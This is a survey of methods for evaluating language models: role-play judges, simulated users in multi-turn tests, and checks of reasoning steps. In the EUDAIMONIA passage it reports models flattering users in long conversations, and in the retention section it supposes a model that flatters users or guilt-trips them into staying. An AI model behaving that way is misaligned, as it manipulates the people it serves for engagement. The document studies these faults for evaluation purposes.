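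The gap between people and models is real, but its size is hard to estimate. The researchers started with more than 110,000 exchanges and kept about a quarter, discarding short replies and any item that another model, Qwen-max, answered correctly with more than 50% confidence. This filtering makes the test much harder for models than ordinary dialogue. The students also saw a different sample, 50 items each from those that DeepSeek-R1 had confidently got wrong, so the difference between 90.8 and 68.8 is not a reliable measure of the gap.

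Most role-play tests label the speakers in the transcript, so even a judge that fails PersonaEval can do its usual job. The Harry Potter error is still relevant, because the model relied on a stereotype of Ron's voice and ignored the evidence in the scene. The same habit could lead a judge to mark down a character who has a good reason to depart from the stereotype.

Models that reason before answering did better on PersonaEval. Extra training on role-play data made ByteDance's Doubao models worse at the task, and taking a majority vote over several attempts hardly helped. The newest models that Zhou and colleagues tested date from mid-2025, and since general ability and reasoning helped most, current models probably score higher.

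### Style in group conversation

Newer models still often disagree with people when judging group conversation. *Style over Substance* (Samanta, Shohan et al., ICLR 2026) reported that judges including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash had kappas of only 0.11 to 0.17 with human judgments of social dialogue among several speakers. On a balanced two-way choice, that would mean 55% to 59% agreement, compared with 50% by chance.

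The researchers looked for the cause with ablations, which change one ingredient at a time, and stress tests, which give judges extreme cases. The judges responded to content enough to detect when a conversation drifted far off topic, but they preferred lines in the style of a chatbot assistant to natural dialogue. Samanta and colleagues conclude that the judges were classifying style rather than evaluating the conversation. In role-play, this bias would penalize good replies from characters who shouldn't sound like an assistant, such as a sulky teenager who might answer "dunno".

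Other studies found better but still limited agreement between model judges and people. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5's scores for everyday conversations correlated with people's at 0.34 for intention and 0.35 for style. With only 50 samples, either true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6. In *From Memory to Behavior* (2026), which studied models imitating social-media influencers, a judge given reference material reached 0.56.

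*Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that a judge's marks for dialogue on a five-point scale matched a person's exactly 64% of the time and were within one point 94% of the time. Agreement within one point is a loose standard on this scale, since a judge that always answered 4 would meet it whenever the person gave a 3, 4 or 5. The person was one of the study's researchers.

### Adapting to one person

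In July 2026 Zhu and colleagues argued that stored conversations can't measure how a system adapts to a particular person. In a stored conversation, the user's next message is the same whatever the model says, so the model gets no reactions to its own lines that it could adapt to. Yuan and colleagues had already objected that CharacterEval mainly tests imitation, since the model continues a dialogue it didn't write.

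As the first section described, rewriting the character's earlier lines moved models' scores by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. The gap between scores with good and bad histories was 0.57 for DeepSeek V4 Pro but 0.10 for GPT-5.1.

Part of the effect came from the judge. When Zhu and colleagues kept the replies fixed and swapped only the history the judge saw, the weaker replies averaged 4.30 after the bad history and 3.85 after the good one, apparently because they looked worse by contrast. But the history mattered mainly because it changed what the models wrote.

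They instead let each system hold its own conversation from the character's opening line. Five simulated users, each trained on one volunteer's past messages, play the volunteers. GPT-5.5 then marks the replies with a rubric built from the corresponding volunteer's ratings. One rubric rewards playful repartee, and another rewards restraint and useful information.

The researchers tested the rubrics on held-out real conversations. They took pairs of replies from the same conversation that a volunteer had rated differently and checked whether the judge ranked them in the same order as the volunteer. The judge matched the volunteer's order 61.3% of the time with the personal rubrics and 50.7% of the time with a general rubric, which is about chance. It matched 46.7% of the time with a rubric rebuilt from six categories published by the AI company MiniMax, though this was not MiniMax's full method.

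General judges predicted entertainment quite well in PingPong, but they were predicting the average opinion of five onlookers, over conversations with more than a dozen models of very different quality. Ranking one participant's reactions within a single conversation is much harder, and it is closer to what a companion app needs.

The personal rubrics also varied in accuracy, reaching 71% and 74% for two volunteers but only 53% to 54% for the other three. When the rubrics ranked 16 systems, Qwen3-Max came first for one volunteer and thirteenth for another. The thirteenth place is more believable because it came from the most accurate of the five rubrics, while the rubric that put Qwen3-Max first was right only 54% of the time. No volunteer talked to all 16 systems, so there is no human ranking to check against.

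In free conversation, each system faces different messages, so luck could affect the scores. Repeating the whole test gave nearly the same ranking, with correlations of at least 0.959. Changing the judge affected the ranking more. For whole conversations, GPT-5.5's ranking correlated at 0.70 with Claude Opus 4.8's and 0.53 with DeepSeek V4 Pro's. Stored conversations remain an inexpensive way to test a model's knowledge of its character, and a designer can give every model exactly the same trap.

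### Retention

Companies that run character or companion apps can measure what their users do. Gusev mentions user ratings and retention, the share of users who return after a given time, and notes that both require many users. These measures come directly from users, whose reactions outside judges predict badly. A company can also give two versions of a model to random groups of users and compare how many return.

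Retention doesn't show why people return. They may do so out of habit or loneliness, or because they have spent weeks building a relationship with one character. A model that flatters its users, or makes them feel guilty for leaving, could raise retention while playing its character badly, and a story with a satisfying ending could lower retention. Conversation length is equally ambiguous, since people leave when they are bored and also when a scene is finished.

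User ratings have a different weakness, because people who stop using an app also stop rating it. Suppose 60 of an app's 100 users rate it 4 out of 5 and the other 40 rate it 2, for an average of 3.2. If the 40 leave, the average rises to 4.0, although the model hasn't changed.

Asking people to rate individual replies would show what they liked and when. The five volunteers in Zhu and colleagues' study rated about 1,000 turns each, but few customers would agree to interrupt a scene that often.

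## Multi-turn dialogue and simulated users

In role-play and other long conversations, a person's next message depends on what the model has just written. Evaluators can deal with this by replaying a recorded conversation and scoring the model's next reply, asking people to talk to the model, or having another language model play the user.

### Three test designs

Replaying real conversations is cheap to run and gives every model the same input. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses replay to test for undesirable behaviour such as flattery. The model replies to each user message in a real conversation, given the recorded conversation up to that point, and Claude Opus 4.6 checks each reply for specific faults. Grok 4.7 did best of 16 models, with faults on 20.1% of the checks. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked fifth and sixth when they answered only opening messages, but 11th and 14th on longer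 conversations, mainly because they flattered users and imitated human speech far more often in those.

Replay also works for narrow tests of memory. On the stored Chinese dialogues of Ye and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro remembered users' constraints well but tracked changing facts poorly. For example, after a user had revised a price several times, it gave an outdated figure.

Replay fails when the tested model would have answered differently from the recorded assistant. Suppose a person asks for a hotel in Lisbon, the recorded assistant lists three, and the person writes, "Does the second one have parking?" A tested model might have asked about the budget instead. If the program then sends the recorded question, "the second one" refers to nothing. The evaluator can keep the recorded list in the history so that the question makes sense, but then the model has to continue from a reply it would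 not have written. Either way, the evaluator can't tell whether asking about the budget first was a good idea.

Human users respond to the model's actual replies, but they are expensive. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, had 107 crowd workers hold 909 conversations with nine models. The conversations averaged more than 20 minutes and cost about $10,000 in total. Results also vary from person to person. In 34 cases, two workers tackled the same maths problem with the same model as their tutor, and in 12 of them only one worker reached the right answer. Arena's public votes also come from real users, but most of the conversations are very short.

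A simulated user, like the interrogator in the role-play test PingPong, reacts to the model and costs a few cents per conversation. It can also hold the same kind of conversation many times with every model.

### One instruction in several messages

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) used a simulated user to measure how much worse models perform when a request arrives piece by piece. They took about 600 single-message tasks that programs or model judges could already score and split each into several pieces.

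One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. It is split into five pieces. The first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and the others mention his sister, the rate of 20 an hour, the target of 60 and finally the melting. If the pieces arrive in that order, a model that answers after the fourth will probably say three hours. The correct answer is five hours, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour after melting.

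Each model received every task as the original instruction, as a list of reworded pieces in one message, and as the same pieces sent one per message. The list form tests whether the rewording alone made the task harder. When the pieces were sent separately, GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing the piece that best fitted the conversation and phrasing it naturally. Nobody told the tested model that more information was coming. The researchers ran 15 models ten times on each task and form, which produced more than 200,000 conversations and cost about $5,000.

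The table gives GPT-4.1's average scores out of 100.

| Task | Original instruction | List in one message | One piece per message | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 | 75% |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 | 49% |
| Software commands | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 | 66% |
| Maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 | 77% |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 | 52% |
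| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 | 50% |

Across all models and tasks, scores were 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces. This is a relative drop, so a fall from 90 points to 55 would count as 39%. When models received the pieces together in a list, they kept 95.1% of their original scores, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The conference version, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), points out that the scoring even favoured the split form, because a model could answer after every message and keep its best score but had only one attempt at the original instruction.

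To separate lost ability from lost consistency, Laban and colleagues looked at the ten scores, $S$, that a model got on the same task. They took the 90th percentile as the model's aptitude, $A$, and the distance between the 90th and 10th percentiles as its unreliability, $U$:

$$A = P_{90}(S), \qquad U = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S)$$

Splitting the instruction lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. A model's good and bad runs on the same task typically differed by about 50 points. Stronger models were more consistent on the original instructions, but all 15 models were about equally inconsistent on the split ones.

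The result follows partly from how these measures are defined. Four of the six tasks score each answer as either 100 (right) or 0 (wrong). A model that solves a task in five runs out of ten therefore has the same aptitude, 100, as one that solves it every time, and all of its lost score counts as unreliability. The finding does show that models could still solve most of the tasks some of the time.

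Models tended to give a full answer too early, guess at missing facts, and keep relying on those guesses after the facts arrived. Scores for the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, fell about as much as the others'. Repeating all the earlier pieces of the instructions in each new message raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1 to 65.3, still far below its 93.0 on the original instructions. With the temperature lowered to 0, unreliability was still about 30 points.

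The loss didn't appear when the researchers split a translation task by sending a German document two sentences at a time. A model can translate each pair without revising what it has already written, whereas learning that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer. Many older multi-turn tests resemble the translation task, which may be why they made models look better at conversation.

Laban and colleagues checked several hundred conversations by hand and found simulation errors in fewer than 5%, and errors that hurt the tested model in fewer than 2%. They think losses with real people are probably larger, because their simulated user always supplies every fact and never gives up. But a real person might say that a premature answer was wrong, while the simulated user just revealed the next piece of information.

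### Newer models on split instructions

Laban's team found an average accuracy drop of 33% in models from GPT-5 onward, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some of these models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already lost just 16% on them in the original study.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, compared full and split instructions on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The size of the loss depended on both the model and the task, and doing well on full instructions didn't guarantee a small loss on split ones. To test whether a model's own earlier replies were misleading it, they took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last one again. Scores rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

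Li and colleagues took 237 conversations that had gone badly and tried replacing single earlier replies. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of these improvements must be luck, since the researchers started from failures and tried several replacements in each. On a subset with one model, Qwen3-14B, replacing a reply still did better than rerunning the conversation. The experiment replayed existing conversations, so it leaves out how a user would have reacted to the changed replies.

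Other researchers think that models can do these tasks but misread what the user wants. Two results support this view. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), using a second model to rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions reduced the drop in performance. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), training models to give the same answers in conversation as they gave when they had complete instructions closed much of the gap between the two settings, though the study had only about 100 test instructions per task.

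The loss also varies with the setting. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before answering. Most did worse when a question was split across several messages, but at least one kept nearly all of its single-message performance. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested what happens when users clarify a request, reject an answer or revise what they asked for. Frontier models did worse in these conversations than on equivalent single messages, and the loss could persist or grow as a conversation went on.

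### Building a simulated user

Most simulated users have more freedom than the one in the split-instruction experiment, which had a fixed list of facts to reveal. They usually work from a prompt with a profile, a goal, some hidden information and a stopping rule. In a test of an airline's chatbot, the profile might describe a retired teacher who writes short messages, and the goal might be to move a flight from Tuesday to Thursday. The hidden information might be that the teacher will pay up to $50 for the change but won't mention this unless asked. The stopping rule might end the conversation once the chatbot confirms a new flight, or after ten messages.

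A program then passes messages between the two models. The simulator receives its whole prompt and the conversation so far, while the chatbot receives only the messages. If the chatbot also had the hidden information, it could finish the task without talking to the user. A chatbot that never asks about cost might report that no free change is available and stop there, a mistake the test would expose.

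A simulated user's goal needs the right amount of detail. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that they couldn't steer a simulator towards a task without giving it a goal, but that it recited the facts if they gave it a complete set. They instead gave it a short summary of what the user wants and left the details and wording to the simulator.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) tests how AI affects the people who use it. Its simulated users have a persona and a hidden aim of drawing out bad behaviour. To choose the simulator, five experts blindly rated how realistically six models played users, and Claude Sonnet 5 came first. Every tested model talks to the same simulator, so no model scores lower because it was given a more demanding one. Conversations end at a stop signal or after six turns. The limit makes the test cheaper to run,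 but harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot would take much longer to appear.

### Checking simulated users against people

SimulatorArena tests whether simulated users lead to the same ratings of models as real ones. In 909 conversations, workers either had one of nine models tutor them in maths or wrote a document with its help, then rated the model from 1 to 10. Dou and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user in the same tasks with the same models and rate the results. They averaged both sets of ratings within each of 27 groups, such as one model on the easiest maths problems, and compared the averages.

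With a basic prompt, the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. Adding user profiles raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. The profiles described habits such as message length, along with how well a student understood each concept or which tone and layout a writer preferred. Real students wrote about 16 words per message, while the simulator wrote about 90 without a profile and 24 with one. A simulated conversation with a profile cost about 10 cents, compared with $5 to $7 for a human one.

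Part of the remaining disagreement comes from the rating rather than the simulated user. When GPT-4o rated the real conversations, its ratings correlated with the workers' at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for documents. Using simulated users therefore lowered the correlation only a little in tutoring but more in document writing, where the user contributes more of the content.

These correlations may be higher than an evaluator would get in everyday use. GPT-4o wrote each profile from the same real conversation that the simulation was supposed to match, which an evaluator wouldn't have for a new user. The researchers also tried several kinds of profile and reported the best. In document writing, people rated all the models about the same except the two weak Phi-3 models, so some of the agreement may come from the simulation rating those two lower.

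Naous and colleagues trained a model to simulate users instead of prompting an assistant to imitate them. They started from Llama 3 8B before any assistant training, and taught it to predict what the person would write next in 343,951 real ChatGPT conversations, including when the person would stop. The resulting model, UserLM-8b, had an F1 score of 63.5 for recognising when to end a conversation, compared with 1.4 for GPT-4o, which almost never stopped.

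Assistant models prompted to play the user also slipped out of that role. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, as the user, stayed in its role 39% of the time and otherwise tried to answer its own question. GPT-4o-mini stayed in role 80% of the time, even though it is a smaller model and a weaker assistant, and UserLM-8b did so 94% of the time.

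The tested model's score depended heavily on the choice of simulator. On 65 maths and coding tasks, GPT-4o scored 74.6% with another copy of GPT-4o as the user and 57.4% with UserLM-8b. Naous and colleagues regard the lower score as more realistic, but no real people did these tasks in their study. UserLM-8b skipped unnecessary details more often than the GPT-based simulators did, and much more often added demands that weren't in the task. Real users do both, but a small model may also add demands by mistake, and a simulator that makes a task harder isn't necessarily more realistic.

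*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) gave Google's simulated users a harder test. Its dataset contains 4,146 conversations in which 897 people shopped for clothes with a recommendation chatbot. About a fifth of the conversations used a deliberately bad chatbot, which misread keywords and focused on trivial details. Afterwards, people rated how they had felt at each turn, reporting frustration in 16% of cases with the bad chatbot and 6% with the good one.

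The bad chatbot matters because an evaluator needs a simulated user that responds differently when an assistant is poor. Meshi and colleagues built some simulators only from conversations with the good chatbot, then had them talk to the bad one. These simulators expressed more frustration, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations, as real shoppers had. A simulator given only a written prompt adapted less realistically.

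None of the simulators passed as human. A model trained to tell real conversations from simulated ones was right 99% of the time, and even a simple program that counted words and word pairs was right 92% of the time. But a simulator with odd vocabulary may still be useful for evaluation if it expresses annoyance at the right moments. A simulator that never does so would make every assistant look good, however fluent it is.

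Some faults in simulated users show up only across many conversations. If one real user in ten gives up in frustration and no simulated user does, each simulated conversation may look plausible while the whole set is unrealistic. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) therefore compares about 1,000 real conversations from 16 fields with simulated ones on the distribution of eight features, such as users' states and the form of their messages. Simulated users tended to lack the misunderstandings and obstacles that real people bring, so tests that rely on them may be too optimistic.

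*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found the same bias by comparing 31 simulators with 451 people. The people carried out the 165 tasks of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that normally uses a simulated customer. The simulators gave uniformly more positive feedback than the people did, and more capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people.

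### Scoring turns, conversations and outcomes

An evaluator can score each reply, the whole conversation, or its outcome. Scoring each reply shows where a model went wrong, as long as the judge sees what the model saw. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on the opening request and 68.6% on the second follow-up. But the judge didn't see the evidence the model had gathered earlier, so it may have marked correctly reused facts as unsupported. GPT-5.4-mini lost only 2.1 points over the same stretch, but it started at 57.6%, so its smaller drop doesn't mean it is better at conversation.

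Scoring each reply separately can miss faults that only show across several replies. For example, a model might ask a sensible question, accept the answer politely and ask the same question again five turns later. A judge that reads the whole conversation can catch this, but it has to decide how much one bad moment should count. In the EUDAIMONIA results, Grok 4.7 failed 20.1% of the checks, but 39% of its conversations contained at least one failure. The share of conversations with a failure tends to rise with conversation length, so comparing models on it is only fair if their conversations were of similar length.

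To test the simulated user itself, *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) recommends evaluating whole conversations and also comparing single simulated messages with what real customers wrote at the same point. A poor simulator is easier to detect over a whole conversation, but the other model could also have made the conversation unrealistic. Comparing single messages helps to separate these two causes.

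Outside judges also struggle to tell how the user felt. Meshi and colleagues compared shoppers' satisfaction ratings of their own conversations with estimates from a model judge and from human outsiders. The correlation with the shoppers' ratings was only 0.17 for the model and 0.16 for the outsiders. The model and the outsiders agreed much more closely with each other, at 0.58. A judge can therefore pass the usual check, agreement with human raters, without measuring what the user experienced.

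Evaluators also have to be careful when counting replies. If a model misunderstands the request in its second reply, the next eight may all be wrong for the same reason, so ten replies from one conversation contain less information than ten replies from ten conversations. For $n$ conversations of $m$ replies each, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores of replies in the same conversation, the equivalent number of independent replies is

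$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 100 conversations of ten replies each and a correlation of 0.3 between replies in the same conversation, the 1,000 replies give about as much precision as 270 independent ones. If half of them pass, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, compared with 3 if all the replies were independent. Li and colleagues account for this by resampling whole conversations. They draw conversations at random from the results, keep all the scores from each one, and recalculate the average, repeating this 10,000 times to see how much the average varies.

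Outcome scoring avoids much of this difficulty by giving each conversation one result. It works well for a booking, because a program can check whether the airline's records show the right passenger on the right flight. But the result doesn't reflect how the conversation went, so a chatbot can pass after annoying the customer for 20 minutes.

In tutoring, the outcome is a weaker guide. Dou and colleagues recorded whether the student ended with the right answer, but a tutor that gave the answer away would do well on this measure without teaching anything. Outcomes can also differ from ratings. With simulated students, Gemini 2.5 Pro received an average rating of 8.36 and Phi-3 Medium 6.35, but the students reached the right answer about equally often, in 48% and 51% of cases.

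When a user asks for advice, a test has no record to check at the end of the conversation. Someone who asks whether to leave a job may not know for years whether the advice was good, may not follow it, and can't see what would have happened otherwise. A companion chatbot often has no task to complete, and a user who feels better after one conversation may be worse off after a year of them. Simulated users don't experience these long-term effects, so the test has to rely on a judge's opinion of the transcript.

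## Logical reasoning: checking the steps as well as the answer

Suppose a problem states that every violinist in an orchestra reads music, that everyone who reads music attended a workshop, and that Ana is a violinist in the orchestra who attended the workshop. It then asks whether Ana reads music. A model answers, "Everyone who reads music attended the workshop, and Ana attended it, so yes." The answer is right because Ana is a violinist and all the violinists read music. But the argument is invalid, because people who don't read music may have attended too. A test that scores only the answer would count this response as correct. If the problem didn't mention that Ana is a violinist, the same argument would still lead to "yes", although the facts would no longer settle the question.

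### Fully automatic logic tests

Some logic tests need no human judgement to score. In logic grid puzzles, such as those in ZebraLogic, the model gets clues about who lives in which house and must work out the whole arrangement. A program can generate the puzzles, and *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) describes using a solver to confirm that exactly one arrangement fits the clues. Guessing rarely works, because four houses, each with a different owner, pet and drink, have 24³, or 13,824, possible arrangements.

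Other tests use entailment labels. The model reads premises and a conclusion, then decides whether the premises make the conclusion true, false or uncertain. Programs write the problems in RuleTaker and ProofWriter from templates, so the labels are reliable but the language is narrow. People wrote the problems in FOLIO, along with a logical formula for each sentence. Guessing is a bigger problem in these tests because there are only three labels.

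Human-written labels can also be hard to confirm. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026) examined 763 FOLIO problems that had a true or false label and readable formulas, and found that the premise formulas didn't support the label in 354 of them. Many of these failures came from the notation. In 75 problems, for example, the conclusion used a term that appeared nowhere in the premises. The English problem and its label may still be correct, but a program can't verify them.

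Neither type of test checks the steps, and how much this matters depends on what counts as a bad step. In the physics study described in the first section, 24 of 154 solutions with right answers contained a false step. Yeadon and colleagues found that eight of these errors were in a line of thought that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips too small to change the answer. Only the other two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. One of these two questions asked whether a resonance frequency in a model of a violin rises or falls when the player adds a mute. The language model argued instead that the amplitude falls, and its answer was right only because the frequency also falls.

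*Reasoning Jury* (2026) used a group of models to look for defects in solutions to a 2026 maths competition. Solutions with the right answer had an average of 0.99 defects, 0.17 of them fatal, while solutions with the wrong answer had 4.86, 2.31 of them fatal. Whether the answer is right is therefore a fairly good guide to the quality of the reasoning in physics and competition maths.

Correct answers may be a poorer guide to sound steps when a model reasons from a text. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people label each step of 437 solutions to logic-exam and document questions. Among solutions with at least one step that the text didn't support, 49.5% still reached the right answer. The researchers had picked solutions on which model judges disagreed, so the share could differ in ordinary use.

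### Right answers with planted flaws

A judge that can't spot bad steps is no help in finding these cases. Sun and colleagues tested this ability in a study that appeared in June 2026 and that they extended in November. They started with maths problems that had correct solutions, mostly school word problems and competition questions, and made 1,001 flawed versions that kept the right answer. The flaws were of four kinds:

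- Missing premises: the question loses a fact it needs, so the solution uses a number from nowhere.
- Shuffled reasoning: the steps appear in random order.
- Missing reasoning: the solution skips an essential step.
- Circular reasoning: the solution asserts the answer in impressive language without deriving it.

Nine models, from OpenAI's o1 to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, graded each solution from 0 to 3. Under the instructions, only entirely correct work earned a 3, so a model succeeded if it gave a flawed solution any lower grade. The models also solved the original problems and graded two control sets, one of sound solutions and one of solutions with both flawed reasoning and a wrong answer.

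The researchers then gave a smaller set of the same tasks to 195 American adults, who each solved three problems and graded nine solutions for $10 plus small bonuses.

| Task | Nine models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | 94.7% or more | 80.8% |
| Grading sound solutions | 90.5% or more | 83.1% |
| Grading bad reasoning with a wrong answer | 97.4% or more | 80.3% |
| Grading bad reasoning with a right answer | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

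On the last task, o1 scored 25.2%, GPT-5 51.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9% and Claude Fable 5 83.4%. Sun and colleagues emphasise that people were only about six points less accurate at grading these solutions than at solving problems, while every model had a larger gap. But people solved fewer problems, which left less room for a gap. They also saw only the easier school problems, whereas the models' scores include competition questions, which the models graded less accurately. People also marked down 17% of the sound solutions, so they may have caught some of the flawed ones by being strict in general.

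A model wrote the flawed solutions for the control with wrong answers, so the judges might have recognised its style. To check this, the researchers had the model write 240 more that imitated the original solutions. The five judges they retested still caught between 89% and nearly 100% of them.

### Answer confirmation bias

Sun and colleagues attribute much of the gap to what they call answer confirmation bias. A judge works out the answer, finds that the solution's answer matches, and then accepts the steps. In one problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stops after 20 miles and stops again 15 miles before the end. The flawed solution goes from 40 miles remaining after the first stop to 25 miles between the stops without subtracting the 15. DeepSeek R1 identified the omission but concluded that the student had done the subtraction "internally", and gave full marks.

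GPT-6 Astra was similarly generous in grading a circular solution that appealed to a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", crediting the student with an equation they hadn't written.

To test whether the right answer was causing models to accept flawed solutions, the researchers ran an experiment on four open-weight models. They took flawed solutions that a model had accepted, raised the final answer by one, so that 9 became 10, and recorded the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) at the altered answer. Then they had the model read the original solution again, with its activations at the answer replaced by the recorded ones. This changed 52% to 86% of the verdicts from correct to incorrect, depending on the model. Replacing the activations in a single layer changed 14% to 47%.

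The experiment shows that the right answer helped the flawed solutions pass. It doesn't show that the models would otherwise have noticed the flaws, because a wrong answer is itself a good reason to reject a solution. In one example, GPT-oss-20B rejected a circular piece of algebra after the change only because a coefficient was now wrong. A cleaner test would remove the final answer and check whether the model finds the flaw.

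Yeadon and colleagues found a similar effect with errors that nobody had planted. Eight model judges looked for errors in the physics solutions, with and without the correct answer. The researchers scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed. Having the answer raised the judges' average score from 0.637 to 0.796, where guessing gives 0.5. But it helped them find errors only in solutions with wrong final answers, not in those with right ones. A program that compared each solution's final answer with the correct one would have scored 0.888 without reading the steps.

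The researchers also told seven of the judges that a solution's wrong answer was known to be correct. The judges flagged these solutions far less often than when they had the true answer, and less often than when they had none. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of them when given no answer and 19% when given the false one. In 177 cases, a judge had found the exact step of the first error without help. Judges passed two of those solutions when given the true answer and 98 when given the false one.

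A judge can reasonably trust an answer described as correct, so the result is mainly a warning about benchmarks. A test that gives the judge the answer will overstate how well the judge checks reasoning, and a solution that repeats an error in the answer key will look better than it is.

### Are shuffled or missing steps really flaws?

Some of the planted flaws are debatable. One shuffled solution calculates how many hours of a show Jake watched on Friday, with the correct sums in a jumbled order. GPT-5.4's response described the order as "not ideal" but identified no logical flaw, and some teachers would agree. Skipped steps are even more debatable, because nearly all written mathematics leaves something out. People were close to chance at marking down solutions with a missing step, so the standard was not obvious to them either.

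Shuffled and missing steps make up 487 of the 1,001 flawed solutions. A model that accepted all of those and caught every other flaw would score 51.3%, almost exactly GPT-5's result. GPT-5's actual mistakes were more mixed, but the calculation shows how much a low score can depend on what counts as a flaw. Models were generally good at catching circular reasoning, which is a flaw by any standard.

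In one of the six graded examples in the instructions, a solution whose steps are in an illogical order gets 1 out of 3, so a model that gave full marks to a solution with shuffled steps did not follow an explicit instruction. The case against the model is weaker when steps are missing. The instructions mention "logical leaps", but none of the examples shows one, so the grader has to decide how large a gap counts as a leap.

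The researchers trained a simple classifier on GPT-oss-20B's activations. It identified 84% of the shuffled solutions as flawed, while the model's own grades marked 23% as flawed. The activations therefore contained information about the disorder that the grades didn't reflect. This doesn't settle the question, because the model may have detected the disorder and treated it as harmless.

### Translating steps into logic

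Formal logic offers a stricter standard. First-order logic is a notation for statements about objects and their properties, with symbols for "all" and "some". Once a step is in this notation, a solver can test whether its conclusion $c$ follows from the set of premises $S$ that it cites. The solver assumes that the premises are true and the conclusion false, and looks for a situation in which both could hold:

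$$S \models c \quad \text{exactly when} \quad S \cup \{\neg c\} \text{ is unsatisfiable}$$

The argument about Ana concludes $\text{Reads}(\text{Ana})$ from two premises, $\forall x\,(\text{Reads}(x) \to \text{Attended}(x))$ and $\text{Attended}(\text{Ana})$. The step fails because the solver can find a case where both premises are true and the conclusion is false, in which Ana attended but does not read music. If the premises had been that all violinists read music and that Ana is a violinist, no such case would exist, and the step would pass.

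The check must use only the premises the model cited. Given all four facts, the solver would approve the conclusion about Ana, because it does follow from the problem, and would not detect that the model's argument for it was bad. The premises must also be consistent with one another, since any statement follows from a contradiction.

In October 2026, Ansari and Liza applied this check to human-written reference reasoning for evaluating models. They used P-FOLIO, which adds step-by-step arguments to FOLIO and records the premises that each step cites. After removing problems with unusable formulas, they had 386 arguments with 1,514 steps. OpenAI's o3-mini translated the steps, and a solver called Z3 tested the 1,305 that had a usable translation and no structural fault, such as a reference to a missing step. Of these, 1,075 followed from their cited premises and 230 did not.

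They tested the 230 failures again using all the problem's premises, and examined by hand the 39 that still failed.

| Reason for the failure | Steps |
|---|---|
| Follows from all the premises but not from the cited ones | 191 |
| Mistake in the human reasoning | 21 |
| Mistake in translating the step | 11 |
| Mistake in the dataset's own formulas | 7 |

Most of the 191 probably have incomplete citations. For example, one step concludes that a German politician belonged to two parliaments, but cites only the premise about the parliaments and not the one about nationality and profession. Others could resemble the argument about Ana, with a true conclusion and a bad inference. The solver can't distinguish the two kinds of error, and the researchers didn't check all 191 by hand.

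Among the 39 steps that failed both tests, nearly half failed because of a faulty formula. In one example, a premise describes an unannounced program named Wildfeed, and the next step correctly says that Wildfeed is a program. The dataset's formula treats "Wildfeed" as a property, while o3-mini treated it as the name of an object, so the solver could not connect the two statements. Another step failed because the human reasoning was wrong. From a premise that a song lacked at least one of three properties, the writer wrongly concluded that it lacked a particular one.

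A step can also pass a check that relies on a bad translation. Ansari and Liza compared 50 passed steps with their formulas and judged 46 of the translations faithful. Only 202 of the 386 arguments passed every check, but this doesn't measure how well people reason, because so many failures came from citations and formulas. Still, with this many failures, a model's disagreement with a human-written argument doesn't prove that the model is wrong.

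Applying the method to a model's own reasoning is harder, because ordinary text doesn't list its premises. *VeriCoT* (2025) translates each step into logic and tests whether it follows from what the solver has already accepted. It labels steps that its logic can't express as "untranslatable" rather than counting them as errors. *LogicTrack* (2026) also writes out each step's unstated assumptions. For example, the step "it's Sunday, so the shop is closed" assumes that the shop closes on Sundays. The solver can check the inference once that assumption is explicit, but a model judge has to decide whether the assumption is reasonable.

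Another approach has the model write its steps formally, so they don't need to be translated afterwards. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), the model must write each new conclusion as a formula and list the earlier steps and the rule used to derive it. However, the premises are already formulas, which is seldom true outside a benchmark.

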